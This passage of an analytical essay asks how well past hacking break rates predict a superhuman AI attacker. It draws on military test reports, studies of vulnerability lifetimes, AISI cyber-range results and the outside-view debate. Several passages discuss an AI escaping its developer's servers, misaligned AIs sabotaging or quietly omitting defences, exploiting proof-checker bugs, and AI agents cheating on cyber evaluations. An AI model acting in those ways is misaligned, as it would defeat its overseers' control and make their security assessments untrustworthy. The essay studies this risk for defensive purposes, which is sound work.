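Access made a large difference here too. One weapon system kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it, whether or not they were authorised users. It could count as a success or a failure, depending on where the attacker starts. An AI that already runs on its developer's computers starts closer to the insider's position than to the remote attacker's.

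GAO gives no break rate, and its evidence is biased in both directions. Some weapons programme officials complained that testers had more information and access than a real enemy would. The testers and the NSA replied that real enemies don't face the same limits on time and money, so the extra help made the tests more realistic. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, while defence officials said a determined enemy could spend months or years on a target. The tests also generally imitated weak to moderate attackers and avoided some kinds of equipment, including industrial controls. On the other hand, developers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. The nine weapons programmes whose officials GAO interviewed were also not a representative sample.

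The report is more useful as evidence about defenders' confidence in their own systems. Many officials, including some whose systems had never had a security test, believed their systems were secure and cited the protections they had installed. An AI company's description of its own protections deserves the same caution until somebody has attacked those protections.

Later tests suggest some improvement. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, covers tests at nine military commands and four services in the 2023 fiscal year. The outer defences were effective at most of them, and defenders at several commands had got better at detecting and stopping attackers. But attackers who got inside generally succeeded. The earlier calculation assumed that an inner barrier would stop nine intruders in ten, which cut the risk from 39% to 4%. These tests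 give little support for that assumption.

One report covers weapons under development and the other covers commands and their networks, so the two don't form a trend. The later tests also included radio attacks, and DOT&E reported that relatively simple ones caused critical disruptions. Someone who judged the same aircraft and ships only by attacks over ordinary networks would have missed these disruptions.

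A fall in reported weapons problems after 2025 could reflect less testing rather than fewer flaws. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how deeply and widely the testing office could oversee weapons.

### Whether old code represents new code

Software changes, so even a past system that matches the server perfectly may not resemble future targets. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that software is changing in defenders' favour. He was responding to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone by 2030. Buterin includes a chart of bugs per thousand lines of code, which fall over time. He expects developers will eventually use AI to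 find all the bugs in critical software before releasing it.

The chart is weak evidence. Buterin attributes it to a survey of bug rates by an AI research tool, GPT Deep Research. The line applies only if developers use "top-quality security techniques", so at best it describes careful developers, not typical ones. Bug counts also depend on how hard people looked. A lower bug density may not mean fewer bugs if programs grow. If density halves while exposed code triples, the number of bugs rises by 50%. Buterin partly accepts this, since he expects developers of less critical software to use the gains to write more of it.

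In 2025 Google's Android team estimated that its C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, such as buffer overflows, per million lines. Its estimate for code in Rust, a language designed to prevent them, was 0.2. The Rust estimate rests on a single vulnerability in about five million lines, and the Rust code was newer, so people had had less time to find its flaws. But the gap is far too large for those problems to explain. A history of buffer overflows in C is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers will find them in a new system written in Rust, though Rust does not prevent other flaws, such as a programmer forgetting to check who is allowed to read a file.

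AI searches have begun to show how many flaws there are in old code that is still in use. In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had helped to find, and rated 180 of them as high severity. These flaws had remained even though Mozilla had already paid outsiders to find flaws for two decades and constantly ran automated tests. The number of flaws known before April was therefore far lower than the number that existed.

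Few of the 271 flaws would have been enough on their own to take over a user's computer. Firefox runs web pages in restricted processes, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to control the process and another to get out of it. Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. That is better evidence of many familiar flaws than of a new attack class.

The same model found much less in curl, a program that transfers files over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reported in May 2026 that an analysis with Mythos Preview had listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. His team accepted only one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. He considered the excitement about the model mostly marketing, but he also thought AI tools were much better at finding flaws than older code analysers. He estimated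 that earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl.

The contrast between 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and 1 in curl is smaller than it looks, because Firefox has more than a hundred times as much code. Its total amounts to fewer than three vulnerabilities per curl-sized piece. With only one confirmed case in curl, chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The earlier fixes may also have left less to find. If so, curl in 2026 belongs in a different group from curl in 2024, though most of its code is the same. Alternatively, a better model might find flaws that all of these tools missed, as Mythos Preview did in OpenBSD.

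Old break rates will overstate the risk to software whose developers have searched it for flaws with tools as good as the attacker's, and understate the risk where only the attacker has such tools. Buterin grants that a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws in the short term if nobody else had one. People replying to him on LessWrong, under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, questioned whether defenders would ever catch up. Kokotajlo argued that if the only superintelligent AIs were misaligned, they would also be building the defences, and could sabotage them or quietly leave out the ones that would work.

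Ruthenis went further, writing that even if people demanded tools that came with mathematical proofs, a hostile superintelligence would design them to exploit bugs in the proof checker or in human understanding. IronFleet's build tool had a bug of the first kind, which made it approve any program whenever its checker crashed. Its developers fixed the bug easily once someone pointed it out, and people can have several independent checkers examine the same proof. But Ruthenis's point is also a problem for every reference class considered here. Almost all the systems in the record contain only flaws that their developers were trying to avoid, and their break rates would not carry over to code whose author put flaws there on purpose.

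## Which past attackers resemble a future AI

How often a system is breached depends on the attacker as well as the system. DARPA's hired attackers could not take over the rebuilt helicopter in six weeks, but a hundred times as many people working for years might have. Anyone who applies a past break rate to an AI has to ask how closely the AI resembles the attackers who produced that rate.

### Five kinds of attacker

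| Attacker | Skill | Effort and patience | Cost of one more attempt | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Mostly moderate | Hours to weeks, then they move on | Low with a ready exploit, high for a new one | Usually none |
| Paid researchers | High | Weeks to months | A specialist's time | Often their own copy of the product |
| State agencies | The highest among people | Up to years | High, including the risk of exposure | Spies, intercepted traffic and legal powers |
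| Game-playing AI | Far above human in one game | Millions of practice games | Almost nothing | Complete rules and a perfect simulator |
| Today's AI agents | Poor to expert, depending on the task | Hours to days | A few dollars to a few hundred | Whatever the tester gives them |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) sorts human attackers into five categories by the resources they can put into a single operation. Amateurs are roughly equivalent to one competent person working for several days with up to $1,000, and professional opportunists to one person working for several weeks with up to $10,000. A crime syndicate can put ten experienced people on a target for several months with up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state agency uses about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million. For a top-priority operation, the most capable states can assign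 1,000 people for years with up to $1 billion, and some of those people have expertise that is years ahead of public knowledge.

Effort across the categories ranges from about a fiftieth of a person-year to several thousand person-years. The categories describe resources, not measured success rates, and they assume that an attacker with more of one resource also has more of the others. An AI might have as many working hours as the top category but no staff who can enter a building.

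Criminals usually pick easy targets. The UK government told business leaders in an open letter that attackers go where defences are weakest, and the work-averse attacker model predicts the same. But the prediction that attackers will mostly leave well-defended machines alone depends on labour being expensive and one victim being as good as another. Neither condition holds for an AI that works cheaply and whose target is one particular set of weights.

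Paid researchers search the hardest for new flaws, and the Pwn2Own results suggest that they can break most of the products they choose. But they usually stop once the exploit works, whereas a thief still has to move through the company's network and get the data out. AI is already used for this kind of research. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, Schneier on Security, October 2025) reports that the AI company XBOW topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, after submitting more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. The leaderboard does not count the programs in which XBOW found nothing.

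State agencies seem the most natural stand-in for a superhuman attacker. Their leaked files suggest that such an attacker would get into most ordinary organisations through familiar flaws and steal messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. But an agency can bribe an employee or tap a cable, while an AI on a server would have to persuade someone to do such things for it. The comparison can also understate the danger. Agencies hold back because they lose tools and future access when an operation is discovered, but an AI that needed to escape only once would have less reason to be careful.

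Game-playing programs are the only attackers in the table known to be far better than people. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. People had played Go for more than 2,000 years, but a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned it in three days without studying human play and then beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. If hacking follows this precedent, an AI could quickly overtake the best human hackers, using methods that none of them had considered.

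Go suits training by repeated practice unusually well, because the rules never change and every practice game has a clear result. Parts of hacking are similar, since an exploit either works on a test machine or doesn't, but nobody can practice a million times against a particular company's staff. Some defenders also cannot lose, however intelligent the attacker. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no opponent can beat a program that follows their solution.

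In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games, although human amateurs could easily beat their program. One of the team, a strong amateur, learned the program's method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents would have given a defender no evidence about this attack, because none of those opponents had tried it.

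### What more effort would find

Suppose that experts have spent 1,000 person-years attacking a system and have never broken it. If breaks happen at a constant rate, the rule of three puts that rate below about 0.003 per expert-year. Now suppose that an AI does the equivalent of 100,000 expert-years of work. At the highest rate the record allows, it would make

100,000 × 0.003 = 300 breaks.

At the lowest rate, zero, it would make none. The clean record is compatible with both, so it barely helps predict what the AI would achieve.

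If a system has survived *T* expert-years of attack without a break, the expected number of breaks in another *E* expert-years is at most about 3*E*/*T*. To keep that number below 0.05, *T* has to be at least 60 times *E*. Ruling out a break by an attacker who works for 100,000 expert-years would therefore take 6 million expert-years of failed attacks. By Laplace's rule, a system that survived its first 1,000 expert-years would have only about a 1% chance of surviving the next 100,000.

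Both calculations assume that the hundred-thousandth year of searching is as productive as the first. This is false if the system has a limited number of flaws and people have already found and fixed them. If a flaw takes 100 expert-years to find on average, the chance that 1,000 expert-years of searching would miss it is about 1 in 22,000 (*e*⁻¹⁰). If it takes 10,000 expert-years, the chance is 90%. A clean record makes easy flaws unlikely but leaves open whether there are hard ones, and if there are none, the AI will find nothing despite its extra effort.

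### Whether flaws run out

In 2005 Eric Rescorla used a public vulnerability database to test whether finding flaws depletes the supply, and found little evidence that it does. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter looked more closely at a single system, OpenBSD, to see whether software gets worse or better with age. They traced the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the version in which each first appeared.

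In the last version of OpenBSD studied, 61% of the code had not changed since before the first version studied. Code from before that first version accounted for 62% of the reported vulnerabilities. Reports of these old flaws showed a statistically significant decline over time, so OpenBSD did seem to improve with age. But it improved slowly, since the median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

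Ozment and Schechter counted reports but didn't measure how long people spent searching, so some of the decline could reflect less interest in old code. They also couldn't count flaws that nobody had found. One of these, the 1998 bug that Mythos Preview discovered in 2026, was in OpenBSD for most of the period they studied.

Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) studied several large open-source projects and estimated that a vulnerability stays in the code for about four years on average before someone fixes it. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, as they would if people found a constant share of the remaining flaws each year. Google's Android team used vulnerability lifetimes in 2024 to estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4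 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

These estimates support depletion, but they come only from flaws that people eventually found. If some flaws stay hidden for decades, the curve will look as though the whole supply is shrinking when only the flaws that are easier to find are running out.

Recent AI results suggest that this has happened in some heavily searched software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on the same set of tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on 20 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, during which Astra also found and used two unreported ones. This evidence is indirect because the older model had not searched exhaustively. But a better searcher may still find many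 vulnerabilities in software where a weaker one has found all it can.

Fixing flaws can also deplete the supply of them. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* points out that the 271 Firefox flaws found with Mythos Preview are permanently gone. But it adds that many systems cannot receive updates or never get them, and that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. New code also introduces new flaws. Depletion is therefore most plausible for something small that rarely changes, such as a cipher or the seL4 kernel, and least plausible for a company network.

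All of these studies count individual vulnerabilities. Nobody seems to have measured whether attack classes are running out.

### Today's agents, with their failures counted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. AISI reports the number of attempts, so its results avoid much of the selection effect in a list of successful hacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

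| Range | Model | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

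AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave the first result in April 2026, an average of 22 steps completed by Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added the later version's results, including the first full attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier put GPT-5.5's count at two in ten.

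Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so chance could explain the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The cyber ranges also had no defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and that its chances against well-defended ones were unknown.

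AISI then built Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. It encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs software that monitors each machine for attacks. The designers did not deliberately include a way in. The agents started without any login and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

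AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 put the true success rate on this range above about 78%. The results show that the models reliably defeat this particular network, but one range can't show what share of hardened networks they would defeat.

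Zero Energy was also less secure than its designers intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an error in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. No security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. The models' own safeguards against cyberattacks were also off.

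Other features of the test may have understated what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the result. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one.

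Active defenders can greatly limit what an AI attacker achieves. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested AI attackers with and without AI defenders that could change settings and respond to intrusions. The attackers achieved 41% to 100% of their goals without defenders, depending on the cyber range, and 0% to 55% with them. In a military intelligence exercise, the number of machines they took over fell from 16 to none.

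The defenders had advantages that a real security team may lack. In one setup, a single agent had full control of every machine and could secure them all at once, and there were no employees whose software might stop working as a result. Some of the tests lasted only an hour, so a score of zero does not show that the network would have held for a month. Defence could also fail completely. On a simulated company network, a smaller defending model detected the intruder ten times faster than a leading model did, but it locked itself out and left old passwords in place. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

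Irregular's tests used real, current software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 tasks (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model completed a task in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI says that Astra built working attacks against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in tests led by experts. Irregular and OpenAI may be using "hardened" differently, or the experts may have given Astra more help than it had in Irregular's tests. OpenAI has published too little detail for outsiders to check its account.

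Astra improved much less at hiding. Irregular measured a 52% success rate for Astra on tasks about evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison with state agencies is therefore weaker for patience and stealth than for finding and exploiting flaws.

These agents resemble a future AI attacker most in their costs. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. The $1 million budget that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate would pay for nearly 6,000 such runs. If an hour of the agent's work were worth an hour of an expert's, 100,000 expert-years of 2,000 hours each would cost about $2.2 billion at the same price. No human organisation could staff such an effort, yet its cost is within a few times the budget of RAND's top category. Nobody has established that the hours are equivalent,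 however, and many of the agent's hours would repeat the same work.

The results also become outdated quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. In July 2026 AISI found that two models anyone can download matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That month UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had succeeded once on The Last Ones. Past attacks by ordinary criminals may therefore soon be a poor guide even to what such criminals can do.

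### Selection in AI's own successes

Companies choose which AI discoveries to announce, so a list of them can mislead in the same way as a list of famous attacks. Schneier on Security says Anthropic finds it profitable to "hint at capabilities but not prove them" and have others repeat the claims. Schneier accepts that AI systems have become very good at finding flaws, but objects that Anthropic presented its model as special when others could match its abilities.

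Part of his evidence came from AISLE, a security company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models had recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that AISLE had told the models where to look and what kind of flaw to find. Recognising a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding those lines among millions.

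A commenter under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* on LessWrong raised the further problem of false alarms. In AISLE's test, the models correctly reported a flaw in all 18 cases that had one, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 cases that had none. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw of this kind, a tool with those error rates would find it but also raise about 666 false alarms.

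The replication results also vary by model. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, one small model reconstructed the OpenBSD attack in a single run, while another declared the code sound. In a separate replication, Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 found it in none. A writer could therefore truthfully report that small models also found the bug or that they missed it, depending on which result the writer cited.

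Fort replied in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that critics were confusing these small experiments with AISLE's real discoveries. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* credits AISLE with finding all 12 vulnerabilities fixed in OpenSSL's January 2026 release, an impressive result in software that experts have searched for decades. But "12 of 12" is AISLE's share of the flaws that somebody found, and it doesn't measure how often AISLE's searches succeed.

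Anthropic gave a partial denominator for the OpenBSD flaw, about 1,000 runs. AISI's cyber ranges are better evidence because the institute fixed the target and counted every run. Even so, the successes it counted need checking, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds the answer without carrying out the attack has not shown that it could attack a real network.

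### Forecasting something without a precedent

Estimating a new case from the record of similar ones is often called taking the outside view, while reasoning from the details of the case is the inside view. The outside view has worked well for ordinary plans. In 1995 Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their academic projects, and only 45% finished by the date they had been 99% sure of. The students would have made better predictions from how long their earlier projects had taken.

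Yudkowsky accepts such cases. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) and an earlier post, he argued that the method works when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other, as one student project resembles another. A machine more intelligent than any person does not resemble past cases that closely. He also objected that people can choose different groups of past cases and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who says "I'm taking the outside view" may use the phrase to avoid discussing whether the chosen group fits.

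By Yudkowsky's test, human attackers are a better comparison for an AI in effort than in skill. RAND's categories already differ in effort by a factor of more than 100,000, and 100,000 expert-years is perhaps 20 to 50 times the effort of the top category, so the extrapolation in effort is large but not absurd. Extrapolating in skill is harder, because a superhuman attacker would by definition be more skilled than even the best human teams.

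Kokotajlo made a different complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). "Outside view" originally meant taking a base rate from a reference class, and research on forecasting supports that method. But people had begun to use the phrase for many other methods, including extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. The evidence for base rates doesn't automatically support these other methods. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method used.

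His advice helps here because the candidates call for different methods. The Pwn2Own results give a base rate, AlphaGo is an analogy, and AISI's doubling times are a trend. Someone who relies on all three is using three methods that can each fail for their own reasons, rather than consulting "the outside view" three times.

Sceptics reply that base rates are the main check on a persuasive story, and that a person who rejects every comparison can assign the superhuman attacker any success rate they like. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, argued that new theories and abstractions are too easy to invent, so people should first test them on familiar cases where they know the answers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in 2024 that human extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, and that governments should not base policy on estimates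 of its probability.

This is a good objection to precise numbers, whether high or low. If no past group fits, there is no base rate, and an estimate that the AI would fail 99% of the time has no better support than an estimate that it would succeed 99% of the time.

The Zero Energy range is a small test of these methods. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it, so someone relying on that model's base rate would have predicted more failures. Detailed knowledge of the range didn't produce a better forecast. AISI designed it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Someone who extended the trend in AI abilities would at least have expected old failure rates to become outdated quickly. But this is a single forecast that made the news because it was wrong, so it can't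 show which method is best.

### Could an AI have found Rowhammer?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed studying superhuman attackers more directly by asking how hard it would have been for an AI to discover and exploit hardware vulnerabilities such as Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown if people had not already found them. He admitted the analysis would be difficult, but thought serious work on it might produce an obvious answer one way or the other.

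Unlike tests on known vulnerabilities, this test addresses the premise that a more capable attacker would find new attack classes. One participant in the discussion pointed out that writing an exploit from a one-paragraph description is much easier than coming up with the idea for it. Another thought that these attacks required reasoning from first principles, and that nobody was likely to find them by collecting data from a processor and looking for patterns.

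The historical evidence for that view is mixed. Processors had worked ahead in the way Spectre exploits since the 1990s, but nobody published the attack until 2018. Several groups discovered Spectre or Meltdown independently within about a year of each other, which suggests that the idea had become much easier to reach once researchers understood related timing attacks. In July 2017, Anders Fogh published a failed attempt to read protected memory in a similar way, and such failures are rarely published. Automated testing can also find some flaws of this kind. In 2023, Tavis Ormandy of Google found Zenbleed, a leak in AMD processors, by running randomly generated programs and comparing the results, though by then people knew that such leaks existed.

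The main obstacle is that every capable language model has been trained on text about Rowhammer and Spectre, so a correct answer might come from memory instead of discovery. OpenAI had this problem with a much easier test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI feared that the benchmark's browser flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a test of 20 newer ones, disclosed between June and August 2026.

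One solution is to use a model trained only on text from before the discovery. For Rowhammer, that means text from before 2014, and no capable model has a cutoff that early. Someone could train one, but it would have less text to learn from, and a failure might only show that the model was weak. The right cutoff is also unclear, because Intel had applied for patents on protections against "row hammer" in 2012, two years before researchers published the attack on ordinary machines.

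Deleting all the relevant pages from a modern collection would be hard, because a model could work out an attack by reading about the protections against it. The Linux source code contains protections against Spectre, and memory specifications describe protections against Rowhammer. Another participant suggested using obscure vulnerabilities instead of famous ones, which would reduce the problem but make the test less relevant to surprises on the scale of Rowhammer.

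The most practical version of this test would be to wait until researchers publish a new kind of hardware attack, then give the affected chip to a model whose training ended before the publication. The instructions would have to be as vague as "find a way to read another program's memory", because a hint to look at neighbouring memory rows would reveal the answer.

Even a clean success would have a selection effect, because every chip in the test would have a flaw that people had already found, as did the smart contracts that thieves had robbed. To estimate how often the attacker could break a chip chosen at random, the test would also need to include chips with no known flaw and count every promising idea that failed.
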